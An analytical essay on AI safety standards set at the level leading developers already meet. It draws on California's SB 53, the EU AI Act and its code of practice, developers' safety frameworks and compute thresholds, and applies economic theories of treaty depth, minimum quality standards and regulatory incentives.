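# When AI safety standards are set at the level developers already meet

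## What it means for a standard to match existing practice

AI safety standards, in the broad sense used here, are written requirements that governments and companies set to limit serious harm from advanced AI models. They can be binding or voluntary, as long as someone can judge a developer's conduct against them. They include statutes, codes of practice, pledges to governments, and the policies that AI companies publish for themselves. Many of them require something close to what the leading companies were already doing. Anchoring means basing a requirement on what developers already do instead of on the risk it addresses.

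California's legislature openly based a requirement on existing practice when it passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. In the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lawmakers noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety policies "as an industry best practice". They added that not every developer reported consistently, and they made the practice compulsory for that reason.

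A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its safety framework is its published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models. The evaluation organisation METR proposed such frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

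Most frameworks are sets of if-then rules. The "if" is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Developers check whether a model has reached a threshold by running evaluations, which are tests of ability that range from question sets to trials measuring how much the model helps beginners. The evaluation bar is the result that counts as passing, meaning that the model has not reached the threshold.

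The "then" consists of safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and others limit misuse, for instance by filtering the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Many such measures are voluntary, and many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to real-world impact, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes. When a threshold has no stated link to harm, its level must be based on something else, and current practice is the most readily available basis.

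### Where an anchor can sit

Anchoring can decide whom a rule covers. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a term it ties to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Whether the duties apply therefore depends largely on how a model compares with others, rather than on an estimate of its danger. The independent experts who drafted the code of practice for these duties explain in their statement on the *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed the duties would fall on "only about 5-15 providers". Both the Act and California's SB 53 also use a compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's lawmakers recognised the limits of this approach and wrote that models behind the frontier may in future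 pose significant catastrophic risk as well.

A rule can also leave developers to decide what level it requires. SB 53 requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework and comply with it. They must describe how they approach "industry-consensus best practices" and how they define their own capability thresholds. AGORA's copy of the act defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but each company works out for itself what level of capability and what strength of safeguard that definition implies.

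A standard can also match existing practice, less obviously, through the proof it accepts. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the final text of the European code, lets a developer show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise and know of no difference that would materially raise it, and the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation. An older model's presence on the market thus replaces part of the proof that a full assessment would supply. SB 53 has a milder version of this, since a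 developer can meet its duty to publish a transparency report by putting the required information in a system card, the document of test results that several companies already released with each new model.

A developer that writes its own framework can promise what it already does and keep the promise without effort. It can also tie the promise to its rivals' conduct, most plainly through a competitor clause, which lets it relax its safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model without them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could weaken collectively as a result.

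A standard can be anchored in one of these places without being anchored in the others. For example, a legislature could apply a law only to the five most capable developers and still require something none of them has ever done.

### Whose practice, and how it differs from a level set by risk

"Existing practice" can mean what every developer does, what most do, what the leader does, or the best practices of all developers combined. The peer ceiling is based on the last meaning. It is the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion.

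Lawyers have long had terms for some of these differences. German law uses a three-stage model, which KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art* sets out for workplace safety. Generally accepted good practice means solutions that are proven in the field and that most practitioners accept. The state of the art means advanced processes, preferably ones that have succeeded in comparable use. The remaining stage is the current state of science and technology. The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* has a similar pair of terms. Best practice is what providers accept as the best methods "at any given point in time", and the state of the art is the forefront that "goes beyond best practice". Signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with less.

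People may not keep the two terms distinct in use. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) warns that if "state of the art" comes to mean good industry practice, practitioners will probably look to the large technology companies to learn what that practice is.

A standard's level can instead be derived from risk. In the approach that Stelling and colleagues use as their benchmark, a company first states its risk tolerance, the most harm it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then models how the harm could come about and uses the model to set paired thresholds. Each pair specifies how well the safeguards must perform, at a minimum, once a measured ability reaches a certain level. If the safeguards cannot perform that well, the company pauses development or deployment.

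Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give the arithmetic for misuse. For each route to harm, expected yearly harm is

*E[H] = N × P × h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from each success. The model's contribution is the harm expected with AI minus the harm expected without it, added up over all routes. Take some invented figures. A thousand attempts a year, a 2% success rate and $1 million of harm per success give $20 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the total becomes $60 million, of which the model accounts for $40 million. A regulator willing to tolerate $10 million must then require safeguards that remove three quarters of the addition. What other developers do appears nowhere in the calculation.

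Reliable inputs for estimating harm are hard to find. For cybercrime, the same authors start from an estimate of about $500 billion in yearly damage worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their other parameters as illustrative priors. For biological weapons, they judged the public evidence too limited to support a numerical estimate. For AI systems that automate AI research, they did not model harm and instead proposed a threshold based on the observed rate of AI progress. By contrast, a regulator can read about developers' current practices in their published documents. That makes it reasonable to anchor a standard to those practices, but it does not show that the resulting level is safe.

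### Five developers and ten measures

How many new measures a standard requires depends on which existing practice it is set to match. Suppose there are ten possible safety measures and five developers. Developer A takes measures 1 and 2, B takes 1 to 3, C takes 1 to 4, D takes 1 to 5 and also 9, and E takes 1 to 7. No developer takes 8 or 10. The table counts the new measures each developer must adopt under five possible standards.

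| Standard | Measures required | A | B | C | D | E | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all do | 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What at least three do | 1–4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| What E does | 1–7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| What anyone does | 1–7 and 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| All ten | 1–10 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 28 |

The largest jump among the anchored standards is from the majority's practice to the leader's, which raises the number of new measures from 3 to 14. E, the leader, doesn't have to change anything until the standard includes measure 9, which it could learn from D. No standard based on existing practice includes measures 8 and 10, so if the main danger is one that only measure 8 would prevent, the industry could adopt 18 new measures without reducing it. If a sound risk analysis instead showed that measures 1 to 3 were enough, a standard set at E's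 level would impose unnecessary costs.

Real lists are harder to count, because the result depends on how finely one divides them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* checks twelve companies' policies for nine elements. All twelve policies contain three of the elements: safeguards at deployment, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. The rarest element, a stated intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, appears in seven. Six companies have all nine, so a standard set at the majority's practice, the leaders' practice, or the best of all companies combined would require the same nine elements. Nineteen additions would bring all twelve companies up to that standard. But the list records only whether a policy contains an element. Using a finer list of 65 weighted criteria, Stelling and colleagues put the peer ceiling at 54%, against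 a median score of 18%.

### Fixed and moving standards

The table covers only one point in time. Once practice changes, it matters whether the standard is a fixed list or a moving standard. The level a moving standard requires rises or falls with practice, without a new law or agreement.

Suppose the rule is "what at least three developers do", and A and B have caught up, so that all five take measures 1 to 4. D and E also take measure 5. If C adopts it too, a moving standard requires A and B to follow. If instead three developers drop measure 4, only two still take it, so the moving standard no longer includes it, whereas under a fixed list those three would be in breach.

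The AI Act uses both a moving standard and a fixed one. Its definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models, while its compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the European Commission changes it. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, to keep them current with the frontier, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

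Lawmakers don't have to keep updating a standard that follows industry practice, but the standard can weaken if companies become less cautious. In early 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept and speed up its product reviews. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* uses the announcement to illustrate how this could happen to a legal standard that depends on large companies' practice. The paper also acknowledges that Google may previously have been more cautious than the public interest required.

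### Stopping a retreat, and telling whether a standard had any effect

A fixed standard that changes nothing on the day it takes effect can still matter later. Anthropic (2025) made this argument when it endorsed SB 53. It said the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed, and that without it, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Three months later, Anthropic added that under the law, companies could not abandon these commitments "quietly". The argument holds even though Anthropic had an interest in a law that would require its rivals to do what it was already doing.

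How much existing practice a standard protects also depends on the reference point. The five developers in the example take 22 measures in total, counting each developer's separately. A fixed standard that requires only what all five do secures ten of the 22, and the developers could drop the other twelve without breaking any rule. One that requires what at least three do secures 17 and adds three that developers do not yet take. SB 53 protects disclosure more firmly than the safety measures themselves. A large developer may change its framework, even to weaken it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

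This makes it hard to judge from the outside whether a standard has succeeded. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, separates compliance, meaning that behaviour conforms to a rule, from effectiveness, meaning how far the rule brings about desired changes in behaviour. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Apart from evidence that the Soviet Union falsified its figures, compliance was almost perfect, but the quotas changed almost nothing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare such a record to a school orchestra making few mistakes because it plays easy pieces.

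A demanding rule can change behavior even when compliance is low. Los Angeles has failed for decades to meet the limits under the US Clean Air Act, yet the days on which it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated sixty or fewer in 1999. Other causes may have contributed, but Raustiala thinks few would deny that the law played a part. In the five-developer example, a standard requiring only the measures that all five already take would have full compliance immediately but add no new measures. If the standard required all ten measures and every developer took nine, none would comply, but together they would have added 23 measures.

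The same reasoning applies to a standard that prevents a retreat. If A would have dropped measure 2 next year and the rule stops it, A is on record as taking measures 1 and 2 in both years, just as it would be if the rule had made no difference. Telling the two cases apart requires an estimate of what A would have done without the rule. Sometimes a real comparison is available. When Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% within months, and most of them were from other states. The old limit had restrained a small group of drivers and made little difference to the rest. SB 53 allows a roughly similar comparison, because developers below the $500 million revenue line can train frontier models without having to publish a framework. But only twelve companies had published one by the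 end of 2025, and a comparison among so few could easily be misleading.

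## What economic theory predicts

Estimating what a developer would have done without a rule requires an explanation of why it spends what it does on safety. Economists and political scientists have developed several explanations of this kind for treaties, product quality, pollution and factory targets. They did not have AI in mind, but much of their reasoning applies to a single hypothetical developer.

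### A developer that already spends what the standard requires

Suppose that with no rule at all the developer would spend 5 units on safety. Beyond that point, another unit would cost it more than it gained in reputation, customers and avoided accidents. A standard now requires 5. A developer that complies spends its preferred amount or the required amount, whichever is larger, so the standard adds

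*effect = max(0, required level − preferred level)*

At first the effect is zero. The table shows what happens when the developer's preferred level changes.

| What happens | Preferred level | Required level | Actual spending | Effect of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Competition lowers the preferred level | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The preferred level rises | 8 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
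| Competition lowers the preferred level and the developer rewrites the standard | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The developer complies in all four rows, but the standard raises its spending only when competition has lowered the developer's preferred level and the standard's text has not changed. A developer that now prefers 8 can later fall back to 5 without breaching the standard. If regulators had raised the standard to 8 in the meantime, and the preferred level then dropped to 3, the standard would raise the developer's spending from 3 to 8.

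A developer that may rewrite its own standard will act as it would have without one, unless rewriting does it some harm. If announcing a weaker standard loses it trust that it values at 1 unit, it will rewrite only when doing so saves more than 1 unit, so the standard still prevents small cuts to safety. A competitor clause removes that deterrent once a rival has cut its spending, because the developer can then cut its own without rewriting the standard.

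The case where competition lowers the preferred level also takes obedience for granted. A developer that prefers 3 saves 2 by ignoring a standard of 5 (counting everything it doesn't spend as a saving, for simplicity). It will comply only if

*probability of a penalty × size of the penalty > saving from falling short*

If regulators catch and fine one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 8 units. If they catch one in twenty, it has to exceed 40. A standard of 8 would raise the saving from a breach to 5, so the fine would have to exceed 20 if regulators catch one breach in four. A standard of 5 needs no fine as long as the developer still prefers 5.

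The enforcement a rule needs also depends on why developers prefer the lower level. Each developer may be willing to spend 5 on safety if its rivals do, and cut to 3 only because it expects them to cut. This is a coordination problem, and a rule can solve it with little enforcement by giving each developer reason to expect that the others will spend 5. Alternatively, each developer may prefer to spend 3 whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if everyone spent 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the penalty has to be large enough to make spending 3 worse for a developer than spending 5.

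### High compliance and shallow agreements

Political scientists argued over the same point in the 1990s. One group, which Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, had found that states mostly comply with regulatory treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. The group attributed breaches to vague wording, weak administrative capacity, or social and economic upheaval. Its remedy was to settle disputes, offer technical help and make states' conduct visible.

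Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected the advice. States choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. Existing treaties are therefore a selected sample, so compliance with them can't show how states would behave under more demanding ones. The important feature of a treaty is its depth, which they define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In the spending example, depth is the gap between the required and the preferred level. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating the preferred level from the situation at signing or the trend before it.

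In one model of why deeper tariff cuts need stronger enforcement, two countries each charge a 100% tariff. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its tariff low. The only deterrent is that the injured country will abandon the agreement for a while. If the countries value next year's gains at 95% of this year's, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment must last longer. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. An observer who saw countries comply with a 5% cut would learn almost nothing about whether they would comply with a 30% cut.

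The evidence that Downs and colleagues draw from arms control mostly fits their theory. The interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s froze land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish those under construction. The treaties from the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they cut deeply without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount these treaties because the Soviet system whose behaviour would have served as the baseline no longer existed. That is reasonable, but it shows how much the theory depends on a baseline that critics can dispute. They also concede that the argument "fizzles" if most regulatory problems turn out to be coordination problems.

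### Whether shallow agreements deepen

A defender of shallow agreements can answer that they are a start. World trade rules began with modest demands and grew stricter over decades. Downs and colleagues agree, and point out that enforcement grew stronger as the rules did. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a state that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When members created the World Trade Organization, they made approval for retaliation automatic unless all of them rejected it. European governments likewise strengthened their common court as they integrated further.

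Downs and colleagues also acknowledge another route to depth. They write that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation and compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. In the spending example, this is the developer whose preferred level rises to 8. A standard of 8 would then be as easy to meet as the old standard of 5 was, and at first it too would require nothing the developer wouldn't already do. So a standard can become stricter on paper without becoming deeper.

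The number of parties that join may also affect whether an agreement can deepen. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in later work that agreements that start with few members tend to become deeper than those that start with many. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces this conclusion to an assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. For example, if eleven states each want a different limit on pollution and set a common limit by majority vote, they will adopt the one preferred by the sixth-strictest state. If only the five strictest states join, they will adopt the tighter limit preferred by the third-strictest.

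Gilligan then lets members accept different levels. In an example with five states, four would each emit 1 unit if left alone and the fifth, more reluctant state would emit 2, for a total of 6. An agreement among all five reduces the total to 2.18, although the fifth state still emits 1.34. Leaving that state out raises the total to 3.47. The other four also cut less, emitting 1.47 together instead of 0.84, because their cuts no longer secure a concession from the fifth.

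Gilligan's result refutes the claim that broader agreements must always be shallower, but it depends on the strong condition that no agreement takes effect until every invited state accepts. This means no state can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. In his example the reluctant state would be better off outside, and he acknowledges this limitation. An AI developer can usually decline to sign while its rivals go ahead. The differing levels in his model also result from hard bargaining, whereas a developer that sets its own level can pick the one it already prefers.

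Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect large groups to reach shallower deals in a first trade agreement, but not in follow-up agreements, because members of large groups want different things at the start. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, object that depth has several dimensions, including how specific the obligations are. If an AI standard is a common list of measures, the list will probably shrink as reluctant developers join the talks, but a standard with separate obligations for each developer need not shrink.

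### Firms below a floor and firms above it

Unlike a treaty, which binds only the parties that agree to it, a law can impose a minimum on a whole industry. Economists call such floors minimum quality standards. Leland (1979) considered markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Quality tends to deteriorate in these markets because sellers can't charge more for an advantage that buyers can't see. A floor can improve some of these markets, but not all. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that a floor may or may not be desirable, and found that under different assumptions about suppliers' costs, quality isn't generally too low without one.

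A floor directly affects the firms below it, which must improve, leave the market or break the rule. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, showed that firms above it can respond as well. Suppose one firm sells a good product and another a poor one. The difference in quality limits price competition between them. A floor forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which makes the two products closer substitutes, and the better firm raises its own quality to restore part of the difference. The difference is still smaller than before, so prices fall relative to quality and every consumer gains.

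Ronnen's result is the most hopeful in the literature for a standard that leading developers already meet, because the leaders improve too. It requires that some developer was below the floor, so it doesn't apply to a standard set at what every developer already does. It also requires buyers who pay for the quality in question. Much of AI safety protects people other than the customer, and a safeguard that customers don't value does little to set a developer apart from its rivals commercially. Ronnen notes that benefits to outsiders, as with safety products, strengthen the case for a floor, but those benefits don't give the leader a reason to improve.

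The leader may also barely respond to a minimum standard. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009) models two firms that compete on quantity rather than price. The follower starts at a quality of about 4.5 and the leader at 12.6 on the same scale. The leader adds at most 0.055 points for each point the follower gains, so a floor of 6.5 would raise the leader's quality by about a tenth of a point. The follower's profit falls to zero at a floor of about 9.3, so setting the floor at the leader's original quality would drive the follower out of the market.

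Ronnen's welfare result depends just as much on the form of competition. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) finds that when firms compete on quantity, even a mild floor lowers total welfare, the combined gains of firms and consumers. The number of firms also matters. With three firms competing on quantity, Pezzino finds that a floor raises average quality, in contrast to earlier results for more than two firms competing on price. It isn't obvious which of these models fits AI, where companies compete on price, computing capacity and the speed of new releases at once.

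All of these models assume perfect compliance, a simplification that matters more for regulators. *Minimum quality standard regulation* points this out and cites estimates that about 20% of child care centres broke rules such as limits on group size and that 27% of California nursing homes missed their minimum staffing levels. For a firm below the minimum standard, the effects the models predict begin only if the standard is enforced.

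### Why a leader may want a standard it already meets

If a floor at the leader's level can drive a follower out of the market, the leader has a commercial reason to ask for one. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares the strategy in its title with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to sell at a loss. It can gain even if the rivals stay, because they produce less as their costs rise, and it can immediately raise its price or take more of the market. The paper's example is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

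A leading developer profits from a standard it already meets if the standard raises the price at which it can sell its existing output by more than it raises its average cost. Suppose the leader sells 100 units at a price of 10 and an average cost of 7, for a profit of 300. A new standard adds 0.2 per unit to its costs in paperwork and 2 per unit to smaller rivals' costs in new safeguards. The rivals cut production, and the leader can now sell its 100 units at 11, which raises its profit to 380. If customers could easily do without the product, the price would hardly rise, and the added paperwork would reduce the leader's profit.

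Leland reached the related conclusion that industries writing their own rules are likely to set standards too high. The worry about AI companies is that they will set theirs too low, and both outcomes are possible. Firms that already meet a demanding standard may gain from it because it keeps others out, while firms that would all face the same new cost gain from keeping that cost small. Which incentive is stronger depends on who writes the standard and who would have to change to meet it.

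A leading developer's support for a standard is therefore poor evidence of its motives. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, for example, fits this theory and the company's stated reason equally well. A standard supported out of self-interest can still be a good one, because it may raise rivals' costs by requiring worthwhile safety measures they had been skimping on.

### Voluntary rules that keep stricter law away

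Companies may also adopt a modest standard to avoid a demanding law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this for pollution in three stages. Firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. The public sees the result and decides whether to organise and lobby for a law, which the firms would lobby against. Then the firms produce and sell. Because organising and lobbying are costly, the public will accept less cleanup than a law would require.

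In a simplified version of the model with invented numbers, a campaign would win a law worth 6 to the public but cost the public 2. The public would net 4, so firms can prevent the campaign by volunteering measures worth slightly more than 4 to the public. If the campaign would cost 5, measures worth slightly more than 1 are enough. If it would cost more than 6, the public can't gain by campaigning, and firms needn't offer anything. When campaigning is very cheap, firms may find that preventing a campaign costs them more than fighting it, so they volunteer nothing and risk the legislature passing a law. In the full model, voluntary action also changes what the campaign could win, but the pattern is the same.

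Firms that act separately find it harder to head off regulation with voluntary measures, because each would prefer that the others take them. They succeed over a narrower range of campaign costs than firms that coordinate. In support of the theory, Maxwell and colleagues found lower toxic releases per dollar of output in US states where more people belonged to conservation groups. They treat higher membership as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking much stricter law. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

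This outcome is not clearly bad. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under a condition on how the two sides' lobbying interacts, firms and the public both end up better off than if they had fought, once the costs of the fight are counted. The public gets less protection than a law would have brought, but gets it without having to campaign. The proof, however, treats the voluntary level as binding, as when a firm builds cleaner equipment into its factory. A company can revise a published safety framework far more easily than it can rebuild a factory. If a promise of 4 keeps the public from campaigning and the company later cuts it to 3, the public loses the protection that made not campaigning worthwhile and must start organising from the beginning.

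### When this year's best practice becomes next year's rule

Raising a standard whenever practice improves may keep it from lagging behind, but it also weakens the incentive to improve. Economists first noticed this problem in Soviet planning. Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that a factory that met its target got a higher one in the following years, which gave its manager less reason to do well now. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) formalised the manager's choice as a trade-off between the reward for better results today and the tougher targets that follow.

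Suppose a new safeguard costs a developer 2 a year and brings in 3 a year in goodwill for being ahead of its rivals. Without regulation, the developer gains 1 a year, or 3 over three years. If regulators respond by requiring the safeguard of everyone from the second year, the goodwill disappears, since every developer has the safeguard, but the cost remains. The developer's total over three years is then 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, so it does better to hold back. It may still adopt the safeguard if it values it for other reasons, but it has a reason not to tell the regulator.

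Raising rivals' costs can reverse the result. If the new requirement burdens smaller rivals so heavily that the leader gains an extra 4 a year, the same sum becomes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the leader should innovate and then lobby to make its innovation compulsory. A leader can also try to influence the standard before it is set, as in a model Napel and Oldehaver mention, where one firm commits to a quality before the regulator chooses the minimum.

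Evidence on the ratchet effect is mixed and comes mainly from the workplace. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found that workers in their experiments held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and hardly at all when there was. Developers, though, can't switch regulators as easily as workers can switch employers. *The Ratchet Effect*, which draws on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, rejects the ratchet hypothesis for managers. Their targets did rise after a good year, but they tended to find the new targets easier, especially where long-term commitments were more credible. A regulator might get a similar result by promising to keep a standard unchanged for several years after each increase.

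### Predictions that evidence could test

Taken together, these models make claims about AI standards that could turn out to be false.

1. **Compliance from the first day.** Developers should meet a standard set at their existing practice almost at once, whether or not it carries penalties. Widespread early breaches would suggest that ambiguity or incapacity matters more than incentives, as the managerial school held.
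2. **Effects under pressure.** A fixed standard should matter when competition intensifies. Developers under it should keep measures that comparable developers outside it drop. If both groups keep them, or both drop them, the standard has had no visible effect.
3. **Rewriting when it pays.** Developers that control their own standards should loosen them as the cost of compliance rises, for instance when a profitable model approaches a capability threshold. A company that delayed such a model to honour a rule it was free to change would be evidence against this.
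4. **Depth needs penalties.** Where a standard requires much more than developers would choose and the expected penalty is small, they should break it or get it weakened. Lasting, costly compliance without penalties would point to a coordination problem, or to developers that value safety more than the model supposes.
5. **Breadth costs depth under a single level.** Drafters who need many developers to accept an identical list of measures should end up with a weaker list. The loss should be smaller where obligations differ between developers.
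6. **Leaders back their own level.** Companies should favour requirements that they already meet and their rivals don't, and oppose those that would require them to change. Support for a rule that would cost the supporter more than its competitors would contradict this.
7. **Promises follow threats.** Voluntary commitments should multiply when legislation looks likely and weaken when the danger passes. If they grow at the same rate in both periods, firms have some other reason for making them.
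8. **Leaders hold back under a moving standard.** If regulators turn the best current practice into next year's requirement, leading developers should add fewer new safeguards or publish less about them, unless the requirement hurts their rivals more.

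## Definitions and computing thresholds that decide which models are covered

The economic theory above assumes that a standard applies to the developer. Real AI standards have scope clauses that specify which models or companies they cover, and even a demanding requirement has no effect on a model outside that scope. The two main tests drafters have used are how a model compares with other models and how much computation went into training it.

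### Comparing a model with the frontier

In July 2023 several leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the White House document that sets out the commitments, limits any that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as part of that frontier. The model-specific commitments therefore covered no model that was publicly available at the time. The other commitments, such as sharing information about risks, applied immediately.

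The White House's September 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains nearly the same promises as the July version but compares each model with the "most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". It therefore covers the next model that improves on a company's own best, even if the company is well behind OpenAI, whereas under the July wording such a company could release one improved model after another without any of them being covered.

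Neither text makes clear whether "current" refers to the day of signing or the day of each later release. The table uses invented power scores to show how much the choice of date matters. At signing, the leader's best model scores 100 and the follower's scores 60. The two companies then release four models in the order shown.

| Release | July: frontier at signing | July: frontier at release | September: own best at signing | September: own best at release |
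|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, 80 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leader, 110 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follower, 108 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leader, 105 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Models covered | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

If the frontier in the July commitments moves with each release, they cover only the first company to reach a new level, and not a rival whose model falls just short of it. Both texts also compare models "overall", so a model that is weaker in general but more capable in biology could fall outside them. Neither text specifies who should make the comparison.

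The 2024 Seoul commitments also define the models they cover by comparison with the most advanced ones, but they include models that match those as well as models that exceed them. The EU's AI Act does the same. This kind of definition would have covered GPT-4 in July 2023, when the White House wording excluded it by name.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the Act's reference point moves over time, because lawmakers would have specified a date if they had meant the frontier on that date. On that reading, a model no longer meets the definition once others have clearly overtaken it, even though its abilities haven't changed.

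### Why 10^25 and 10^26

A developer can calculate training compute before a model exists, when nobody can yet measure the model's power. Heim and Koessler add that more compute generally brings more capability, that outsiders such as cloud providers can check how much was used, and that a high threshold spares small developers because compute is expensive.

A 2024 estimate put the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 training operations. The EU's threshold of 10^25 therefore covered models at the frontier, several of which already existed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26, which probably covered no existing models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used to train AI models, estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

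*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the American threshold arbitrary. Heim and Koessler suggest that a regulator should choose 10^26 only if it believes no existing model has worrying abilities, and 10^25 if it believes models like GPT-4 need oversight.

California's stated reasons for setting its threshold at 10^26 operations are largely about which companies should bear the burden. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers say they want to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A bill analysis from the California Legislature quotes a statement that the companies above 10^26 "are spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. These are reasons to set a high threshold, but they don't show that danger begins at 10^26. The same threshold appears in the 2023 executive order, according to Brookings' *What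 is California's AI safety law?*, and in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### How many models are above the thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Models above it at adoption | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | Probably none | First in February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Several | 33 by mid-2025 |
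| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | Two or three known | About 30 projected by the start of 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended 2026 | 10^26 | At least the same two or three | Same projection |

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, weeks before the first model above its threshold came out. The order also covered models still in training, so it could have applied to that model before its release.

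By contrast, Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (January 2026) describes SB 53's threshold of 10^26 as one that "no current foundation model meets". Brookings puts it "several orders of magnitude above" current training runs.

The public estimates contradict both. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26. Epoch estimates that it used 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* allows for a factor-of-three error in its most confident records, and Grok-3 would still be above the threshold if the estimate were three times too high. xAI's next model, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4 is less certain, because Epoch's range for it runs from half to twice the threshold. The Brookings claim is much further from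 the estimates, since GPT-4 was already within a factor of five of the threshold in March 2023.

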